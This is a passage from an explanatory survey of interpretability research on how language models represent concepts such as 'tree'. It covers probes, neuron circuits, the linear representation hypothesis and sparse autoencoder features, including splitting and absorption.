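A linear probe gives each unit in the layer a weight, adds up the weighted activations and predicts "tree" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The researcher runs the language model on labelled text, records the activations, fits the probe's weights to some of the examples without changing the language model, and tests the probe on the rest. The fitted weights define a direction, so if the probe does well on new text, that direction distinguishes examples of the concept from other examples.

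Testing a probe on new text matters because a probe with many weights can fit its training examples even when their labels are random. In a layer with 2,048 units, a linear probe can generally fit any labels on up to 2,049 examples. If those labels were random, the probe would do no better than guessing on new examples.

A probe over a whole layer also can't show whether the concept has its own unit or is spread over thousands. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore let the probe use only k units, and varied k from 256 down to 1. In the first section's table of invented activations, such a probe needs one unit to identify the tree in Layer A, two in Layer B and all four in Layer C. The value of k beyond which the score stops rising suggests which version of the claim fits a layer.

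There are too many possible sets of k units to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues first discarded units whose average activation hardly differed between examples with and without the concept. For small k, they then used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the best set among the remaining units. For larger k, they repeatedly fitted a probe and dropped the units with the smallest weights.

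Each probe's score, called F1, combined its precision and recall. Suppose that 100 words in a text concern trees, and a probe picks out 120 words, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82. For a one-unit probe, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents something broader than trees, such as "plant", or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as "conifer".

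In training a probe, the examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians. If the other examples are random words, the probe may find a unit for people in general, because few random words name people. If the other examples are all people's names, it may find a unit for anything political. A probe for trees would need shrubs, flowers and wooden furniture among its examples without trees.

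### Concepts with and without their own unit

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, for more than 100 features. These included the language of a passage, parts of speech and facts about people, but not everyday objects such as trees.

The clearest single neurons were each active for one kind of text, such as French, patents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Neurons like these appeared mainly in the middle layers.

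In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many units seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. This is a case of Layer B, where a small set of units identifies something that none of them identifies alone. Superposition suits phrases particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given word, so the units never have to represent two of them there at once.

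The effect of model size varied by feature. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single units, while parts of speech and compound terms hardly changed. Some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough units to represent abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet separately, instead of using one unit for capital letters. It might similarly have separate units for garden trees, family trees and tree data structures in programming.

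A score that rises with k is therefore ambiguous. A probe for athletes might need several units because each one is polysemantic, or because the model has one unit for each sport. If the second explanation is right, only one of the units should be active for any given athlete. Gurnee and colleagues found units that picked out athletes in particular sports, but most of these responded to any word about the sport, and the hockey unit seemed to be a unit for Canada.

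A unit can also score highly for a concept without being specific to it. One unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen non-title examples to lower the score much.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Critics have long objected that probes can find information the model never uses. A probe's score is evidence for coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's conditions, but not for functional role. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. A probe tests whether a concept can be read from the activations, but testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

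A probe may also learn the category from its training examples rather than find it in the model. The first layer of a language model identifies each word, so a probe with enough weights could learn that "oak", "pine" and "willow" belong together even if the model does not group them. Researchers can limit this by keeping the probe weak, which is one reason to use a linear probe or one with only a few units. They can also test the probe on tree words left out of its training, or check that it fails when they assign the words to categories at random.

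These controls make it more likely that the model has formed the concept, but they don't show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues set single units to zero. Zeroing a French unit in the smallest Pythia model increased its prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 MLP units compared with 12,000 in the smallest, zeroing one French unit increased the error by only 0.2%. That unit plays some part in handling French, but the model hardly depends on it.

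Ablation is also needed because a sparse probe can miss units that matter. If two units carry the same signal, a probe fitted to use as few units as possible will include only one of them. So k, the number of units an observer needs to identify the concept, may be far smaller than the number the model relies on.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds a more demanding standard that an edit should fit the rest of the model's hierarchy of concepts. For example, if a researcher changed the representation of "pine" so that the model treated it as a fish, the model should also treat it as an animal and no longer as a plant.

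### Tracing behaviour back to ordinary units

Researchers can instead start with something the model does and work backwards to the units responsible. Most recent work has used the features learned by sparse autoencoders, because researchers expected MLP units to be too polysemantic for this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that MLP units work about as well as those features.

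Their main test is grammatical agreement. The model is given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose units and 40 others to test them.

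They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by how strongly a small change in that activation shifts the model's preference. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and raising the activation by 1 raises the score for "are" over "is" by 0.2. The unit's attribution is then (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8.

In a real network, the 0.2 would change as the activation moves from 1 to 5. A common method, integrated gradients, averages its values at several points between 1 and 5. Arora and colleagues used another method, RelP, which needs only one calculation. It fixes certain quantities in the network, such as how strongly the model attends to each earlier word, at their values for the given sentence, so that most of the remaining steps are weighted sums.

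Steps that still multiply two signals together need a correction. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each signal by its effect gives scores of 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × 3 = 12, which total 24. RelP halves these scores so that they add up to the actual output.

Arora and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring units, called a circuit, and tested them in the original network in two ways.

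- Faithfulness: they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference remained. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness: they fixed the circuit itself at its average and measured how much of the preference remained without it. A perfect circuit scores 0.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP units. Around 100 were enough to control the behaviour, and around 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. A unit counts separately at each position in the sentence, so there may be fewer distinct units.

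Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they measured units at the output of the MLP block, where the model has already mixed its units together and the axes have no special status. Circuits made from the units before this mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the output. Learned features still had a small advantage with integrated gradients, but it disappeared with RelP. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, and in tests where the attribution method was given only one sentence of each pair.

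### The state between a city and its capital

Agreement in number is very different from a concept like "tree". Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model can answer by first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a unit for Texas would represent an intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

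For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 units with high attribution in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those that other researchers had found by using learned features in a different model.

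They then multiplied each group's activations by some factor and checked the model's answer. For five of the six groups, all except "state", this changed the most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the two Texas units made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

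This is strong evidence that small sets of ordinary units can represent a recognisable concept and that the model uses them. It only partly revives the single-neuron view, because some of these units contribute to the concept without being dedicated to it, as in Layer B. One of the two Dallas units mainly represents Houston, the other represents various places in Texas, and one of the three "say Austin" units responds to words ending in "un".

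The comparison with learned features also counts the units a task needs, without showing how many meanings each unit has. A unit could be essential for the Dallas question and still respond to something unrelated in other contexts. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of the 257 units for their clear descriptions, so we can infer little from those 23 about the rest. Someone looking for a tree concept in a language model should therefore start with its MLP units, but expect to find a small group of them.

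### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

A small set of units is a special case of a direction, and most research on language models looks for directions in general. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They complain that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it for the concept and layer they study.

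The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, has known counterexamples. The weak form covers only some concepts. Lee and colleagues, who credit this distinction to Smith (2024), argue that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because any concept found to lack a direction can be counted among those it doesn't cover.

They therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one concept at a time. The researcher has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and a collection D of texts. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for a text x, and let y(x) be the correct label. The layer represents the concept linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that

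average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where the loss measures how wrong the probe's answer is and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate. If the loss counts mistakes, an ε of 0.05 means that the probe must be right at least 95% of the time. Whether the model uses the representation is a second claim, which requires an intervention with the expected effect on the output.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the concept needs a careful definition. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time about whether a square held a black or a white disc, but 99% of the time about whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The model had the information needed to work out the colour, but colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc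 is black if it is the mover's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move. As in the first section's example of two on/off units, no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

Results also depend on which examples are tested. An older and simpler system, GloVe, represents each word as a point, and researchers tested whether the step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen". Steps like this led to the right word for 75% of the examples in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In more recent models, the relation between a country and its capital is roughly linear, but the one between a company and its chief executive is not. The difference seems to be related to how often the two names appear together in the training text. If concepts behave in the same way, a common one like "tree" is more likely to have a clear direction than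 a rare one.

Researchers can mean different things by "linear". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between storing concepts as a sum of their directions and being able to read them out with a weighted sum. A layer could do the first without allowing the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, if a layer and a rotated copy of it count as the same, claims about directions still make sense, but claims about single units don't.

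### Plants, animals and the geometry of categories

The closest test to "tree" comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the last step of a language model, where it compares its final activations with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A vector v represents a concept such as "plant" if, for every text and every positive α,

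P(plant | ℓ + αv) > P(plant | ℓ)

P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ),

where ℓ is the final activations and Z is any concept that either can vary independently of "plant" or lies below it in the hierarchy. Adding v must make plant words more likely without changing the odds between, say, trees and flowers.

Park and colleagues prove that if vectors meeting this requirement exist, the difference between a category's vector and its parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, suppose that all plants are trees or flowers, and that the vectors are (2, 0) for "plant", (2, 2) for "tree" and (2, −2) for "flower". Every tree word also has the vector (2, 2), and every flower word has (2, −2). Adding the plant vector to the final activations raises the score of each of these words by 4, so the odds between trees and flowers stay the same. The difference between the tree and plant vectors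 is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the plant vector.

Park and colleagues tested whether categories have directions in the language model Gemma 2B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each of 593 noun categories, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. They scaled the results so that members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the stored vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the categories have directions, because the estimated vectors worked on words that weren't used to estimate them, and the same method failed on random categories.

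Park and colleagues also calculated that adding a vector of length one pointing from "plant" to "animal" multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 on average. The odds of a reptile over a mammal hardly changed on average, though the odds for individual pairs typically shifted by a factor of up to about three in either direction. At this last step, the effect depends only on the stored vectors and not on the text, so it doesn't show that earlier layers use a plant direction to compute anything.

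### How much the right angles show

Park and colleagues tested the predicted right angles by measuring the cosine of the angle between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. A right angle has a cosine of 0, and the measured cosine was close to 0 for real parents and far from 0 for randomly chosen ones.

Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is less impressive than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If a parent's vector p and a child's vector c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71. So a random parent fails the test because its vector is unrelated to the child's, whereas a real parent's vector comes partly from the same words as the child's, since every word for a tree is also a word for a plant.

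Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Shuffled vectors still gave right angles when the parent's word list included all of the child's words, so the overlap alone could produce them. When they chose 70% of the words separately for each category, the cosine fell to around −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for real ones. This smaller difference is the evidence that the angles reflect meaning.

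*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on LessWrong, also points out that a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its vectors. An engineer could stretch one set of vectors and compensate in the other without changing the predictions. Park and colleagues therefore had to choose a way to measure angles, and their choice tends to make vectors perpendicular. The critique reproduces the right angles with random, untrained vectors.

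The test also fails for some other concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies it to mathematical concepts, with vectors estimated from whole texts. In two language models, the cosine was about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, so the vectors of a concept and its parent were almost as unrelated as those of two random concepts. Such vectors may show which concepts are close, but not which one includes the other.

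Where the hierarchy appears, it may arise from word co-occurrence, without any special mechanism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Their measure of co-occurrence, which is 0 at chance level, falls steeply with distance in WordNet. The fitted curve gives 0.57 for "tree" and "plant" (one step apart), 0.17 for "tree" and "flower" (two steps), and 0.01 for "tree" and "bird" (four steps).

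They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in this way, the main directions of variation among the words follow the hierarchy from the top down. All the words have the same sign on the first direction. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate trees from flowers and birds from fish. The same order appeared in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's stored vectors. Vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone were also nearly perpendicular where Park and colleagues predicted right angles. A model could therefore learn to represent "tree" under "plant" just from learning which words people use together.

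Park and colleagues' method is also limited to concepts that the vocabulary stores as a single token, so it can't place something like "weeping willow" if the model splits the name into pieces. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* avoids this limit by fitting a linear map from the activations for a specific thing in an earlier layer to the activations for its category in a later layer.

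### Circles, spirals and regions

Some concepts have a shape that one direction can't describe. Lee and colleagues collected examples from several language models and other networks.

| Shape | What it represents | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Whether a film review is positive | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Circle | Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
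| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Rings of different sizes | Position in a sequence | An older type of network, the GRU |

The circle shows that a probe can identify a concept without revealing how the model arranges related concepts. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, then along Monday's direction Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. A researcher who trained seven probes would find a direction for each day and might not notice that the days form a cycle. So a good linear probe for trees wouldn't rule out that the model arranges trees, shrubs and flowers along a curve.

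Concepts might also be regions. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human concepts occupy convex regions of a mental space, which means anything between two members of a concept is also a member. The region on one side of a threshold is always convex, but some convex regions take more than one threshold to mark off. If one direction tracks the size of a plant, with grasses at 1, shrubs at 2 and trees at 3, a single threshold separates the trees from the rest. The shrubs occupy an interval, which is also convex, but separating them takes two thresholds.

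In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical scans, and found approximately convex regions in all of them. Training a network further on particular labels generally made the regions for those labels more convex. Convexity near the output is partly built in, because a layer that chooses the label with the highest weighted sum always divides its activations into convex regions. A more informative finding is that when the regions for the labels were already more convex before this further training, the networks tended to perform better on those labels afterwards.

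## Learned dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that no researcher has labeled, whereas a probe can only find labeled ones. It rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what each direction seems to represent. If a language model has a direction for trees, the autoencoder may find it without anyone having looked for it. But the autoencoder's own training also influences which directions it finds, so a tree feature in its dictionary isn't necessarily a concept that the model uses.

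### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be a layer's activations for one input. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates an activation for every feature i in its dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the layer's activations and bᵢ is an adjustable constant. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by the feature's activation and adds up the results, plus another constant c, to approximate the original activations:

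x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The dictionary usually has far more features than the layer has units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 units. With so many, the autoencoder could simply copy its input, so training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much error the autoencoder may accept to make the activations sparser. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the activations and double all the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A newer version, called Top-K, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero.

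### Splitting a mixed activation

Suppose a layer with two units has activations of 3.4 and 1.2, and the dictionary has three features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.6, 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 0.8, −0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Car | −1, 0 | −3.4 | 0 |

Three times the tree direction plus twice the dog direction gives exactly 3.4 and 1.2, so the autoencoder has split the mixture into a tree at strength 3 and a dog at strength 2. This split could not be worked out from either unit alone, since the first is positive for both trees and dogs.

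With λ at 1, this perfect reconstruction has a loss of 5, all of it from the penalty. If the activations were 2.5 and 1.5, the error would rise to 0.5 but the penalty would fall to 4, for a total loss of 4.5. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are, and in this example a feature with a true strength below 0.5 would get an activation of zero.

The penalty also leads the autoencoder to find a tree direction. A tree alone at strength 3 gives the units activations of 1.8 and 2.4. The penalty for this is 3 in a dictionary with a tree feature, but 4.2 in one with a separate feature for each unit. If trees and dogs always appeared together at the strengths in the table, however, a single feature for "tree with dog" would reduce the penalty from 5 to about 3.6, so training would favour it. The method finds recurring patterns in the activations, and these match individual concepts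 only to the extent that the concepts occur separately.

### Features in language models

Bricken and colleagues first tried this on a language model with a single layer. One of the researchers scored how well an interpretation fitted each feature or raw unit across its whole range of activations, without knowing which were features and which were units. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature or unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, which meant that the researcher could not guess what a typical unit represented. The language model Claude, given an explanation of a feature or unit, also predicted which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%.

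Replacing the layer's activations with a 4,096-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of them kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, so the dictionary leaves out some of what the layer does.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Their best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model rated about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and the strong ones were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were on text about related subjects, including similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also activated on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

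When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The direction can therefore control the output, but the model never reaches such a value by itself. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, is a better test of how much the model normally relies on it. The researchers ablated each active feature in turn for the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". A feature for sadness and one for wanting to be alone had the largest effects on whether the model continued with "sad" rather than "happy".

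They also checked whether the features just matched single units. In a random sample, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in the earlier layers. This is evidence against one unit per concept in this model, but not against small sets of units. Arora and colleagues later found that such sets can account for a model's behaviour about as compactly as learned features.

How clear a feature's meaning is may not match how useful the feature is. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the weights alone which tokens each feature makes more likely. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were semantic. In 88–100% of pairs, setting a semantic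 feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

The exact share depends on where Liu and Deng put their thresholds. The spelling criterion also favours features for variants of one word, so a tree feature that promoted "oak", "pine" and "branch" equally might fail it. Still, their results suggest that listing the texts that activate a feature doesn't fully describe it. For example, some features mainly affect where the next layer attends.

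### Animals, fruit and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues systematically tested words from four categories: animals, fruits and vegetables, cities, and chemical elements. The first two categories are the closest to trees. Each category had 100 to 200 words. For each word, they gave the model a short prompt that named the thing, took the five most active features, and had a language model explain what each feature responded to. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specific to that thing.

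Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended mostly on how common the word was. It was more likely than not to have one once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million features in use, that threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. The word "tree" is far more common than that, so even the smallest dictionary, with a million features, should have a feature for it, though a rare species might need a larger dictionary.

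This test only weakly checks whether a feature covers a whole category. The judges accepted explanations that covered only part of the concept, so a feature for oaks would have counted as one for trees. The test also used a prompt that named the concept, and a feature that is active for the word "tree" can be inactive for many trees.

Failing to find a feature for something isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge of it either. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The model may identify the others through combinations of features. For example, they say that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

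### Features for pictures

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They found features for koalas, parrots and pencils, among others. To score how consistently each feature responds to one kind of thing, they used a separate vision network to measure the similarity between pairs of pictures. They then averaged the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activated the feature strongly. The score can reach 1.

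In each of five layers, the best raw unit scored 0.01. The best learned feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had units, so having more features does not fully explain the improvement. In much larger dictionaries, the best feature reached 1.00. Human judgement broadly supports the score. Online workers saw the top 16 pictures for each of two features or units and chose the more uniform set. Their choice matched the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores differed most.

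The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 nevertheless exaggerates the difference, because sparsity directly raises the score. Before comparing pictures, the score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, ten of them of koalas, and a raw unit ranges from −1 to 1, with koalas at 1 and nearly everything else around 0. After rescaling, the other pictures have a weight of about 0.5 each, and there are so many that the score is close to 0. A learned feature that is active only for the same ten koalas would score about 0.9, although both respond most strongly to koalas. The learned feature's inactivity for other pictures makes it more useful as a simple detector, but a low score doesn't mean that a raw unit responds most strongly to unrelated pictures.

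Pach and colleagues also changed single features in LLaVA, a system in which a language model answers questions about images encoded by CLIP. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. It wrote about pencils once they had raised the pencil feature far enough. When they lowered the knife feature below zero, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph but still described the strawberries and the cutting board.

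In a larger test, the researchers set 1,000 features to a high value one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe a white picture in one word. The similarity between that word and the pictures that most activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. The average similarity is 0.185 between a picture and a random category name, and 0.283 between a picture and its correct name. Many features therefore have roughly the effect that their pictures suggest. One could run the same two tests on a tree feature.

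### Different runs, different dictionaries

If an autoencoder recovered the network's own list of concepts, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions matched closely.

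Only 42% of the features were shared between runs for a small Pythia model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one run's dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Many of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and another run had no such feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

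The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above shared more features across runs than Top-K autoencoders did, and earlier studies of the penalty type, with smaller dictionaries, had found over 90% of features shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, and other researchers have since designed autoencoders to produce more consistent features across runs. The most frequently active features tended to appear in every run, although there were many exceptions, so a feature for something as common as trees may well recur. The study is therefore strong evidence that there is no unique dictionary, but it gives much less reason to doubt any particular feature.

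### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one, which is known as feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In their dictionary with 4,096 features, three did. One responded mostly to the letters, another to the digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

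Bricken and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects the model itself, which has many closely related features that a small dictionary summarises. But splitting also means that we can't say whether a model has a feature for trees without first choosing a dictionary size. A small dictionary might have one tree feature, while a large one might have a dozen narrower ones, none of which covers all trees.

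Absorption is a more awkward problem, because a general feature survives but fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose a network represents any tree with its first unit and whatever is special about oaks with its second. A pine gives activations of 1 and 0, and an oak gives 1 and 1. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct these activations perfectly. In the first dictionary, the oak feature points along the second unit. In the other, it points halfway between the two units, so it includes the tree part.

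| Present | Separate features | Penalty (λ = 1) | Absorbed feature | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine | Tree 1, oak 0 | 1 | Tree 1, oak 0 | 1 |
| Oak | Tree 1, oak 1 | 2 | Tree 0, oak 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Its "tree" feature is active for pines but not for oaks, so it means "tree that isn't an oak". A researcher who looked just at what activates the feature would see only trees and might never notice that oaks are missing. The network itself doesn't have this gap, since its first unit is active for both pines and oaks.

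*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that real absorption is messier than this. The paper examined 36 existing autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of tokens as the general category. In one of them, the feature for tokens that begin with "s" missed 682 such tokens. For 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead, and it also responded to pieces of words such as "estanding". Nearly all the features that took over tokens overlapped with the general feature rather than falling inside it, and half of the tokens they responded to didn't begin with the right letter. By analogy, a tree feature might miss oaks because a feature for hardwood furniture is active instead.

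In the Top-K autoencoders, the encoder usually gave the general feature a positive score for the missing tokens, but other features scored higher and took the limited places. The holes therefore come at least as much from competition between features as from a failure to recognise the category.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption. Each one is trained to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, then from a larger group, and so on, which pushes the early features to be general. These general features still may not match the categories people would choose.

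### Concepts that take several features

Zhang and colleagues also studied concepts that no single feature represents. They treat a concept as a set of examples, and say a group of features represents it if those are the only examples for which every feature in the group is active. With the ReLU encoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. One boundary can separate a concept at the edge of the data, but a concept surrounded by others needs several, just as it takes at least three straight cuts to isolate a patch in the middle of a sheet of paper.

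In an artificial example with a surrounded concept, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405, and a combination of seven reached 0.887. For photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, the best single feature scored 0.446, and five together scored 0.768. Each of the five may look polysemantic because it is also active for other things, but combining it with the other four excludes those. Even when an autoencoder was trained without tench photographs, a combination of features it had learned from other categories could partly identify the fish.

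Allowing combinations of features gives a dictionary more ways to represent trees, but it also makes a match weaker evidence. A dictionary with thousands of features has millions of possible pairs, and a search through enough combinations will find some that fit trees by luck, so researchers need to test them on new examples. Zhang and colleagues found some pairs in Gemma whose overlap had a clear meaning that neither feature had alone. For example, one feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no recognisable meaning, even though they were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. Top-K autoencoders needed combinations less, with a single feature giving the best overall score for 12 of 15 image and text categories.

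The hierarchy of features differed from the human one. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", but of 58,104 nested pairs like this, only 0.8% had a feature for the narrower group that fell within the feature for the broader one. Days of the week had their own features, but these lay outside the feature for time. Pairs found by starting from the features matched human categories much more often. When one feature's examples fell mostly within those of another fairly specific feature, the second was a broader category in 70% of cases, as when news organisations such as Reuters and CNN fell under news media. So a dictionary may well contain "oak" under a broader feature, but the broader feature needn't be "tree". Most of this evidence concerns spelling, however, and categories of living things could behave differently.

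### How features share the work

The features in a dictionary also overlap, and Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that researchers usually measure this badly. The angle between two directions shows only how much the features could interfere. Whether they do also depends on how often they are active together and how strongly, so the researchers multiply the three:

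interference = overlap of directions × share of inputs with both active × average product of their activations

Suppose "tree" and "lawn" overlap by 0.3 and are both active for 10% of inputs, while "tree" and "sofa" overlap by 0.6 but are both active for only 0.1%. If the product of the two activations averages 4 when both are active, the first pair's interference is 0.12, which is 50 times the second pair's 0.0024 even though the first pair overlaps half as much.

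Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of autoencoder on the same activations from a Pythia model. In the most constrained ones, the feature directions overlapped more as training went on, but interference fell from an early peak because features that were active together moved apart. In autoencoders with separate weights for the encoder and decoder, as most have in practice, features that were active together could keep pointing in similar directions and reinforce each other. The interactions between features then amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length.

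This means that a tree feature's contribution depends on which other features are active with it, not that the features are less meaningful. Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure doesn't assess quality. The engineer also partly chooses how the features divide the reconstruction between them, since the Pythia model was the same each time. "The tree direction" becomes ambiguous too, because the direction that detects trees can differ from the one that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the example with oaks, the absorbed dictionary's tree feature adds 1 and 0 for a pine, but the encoder has to use weights of 1 and −1 to keep that feature inactive for oaks.

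### Networks with random weights

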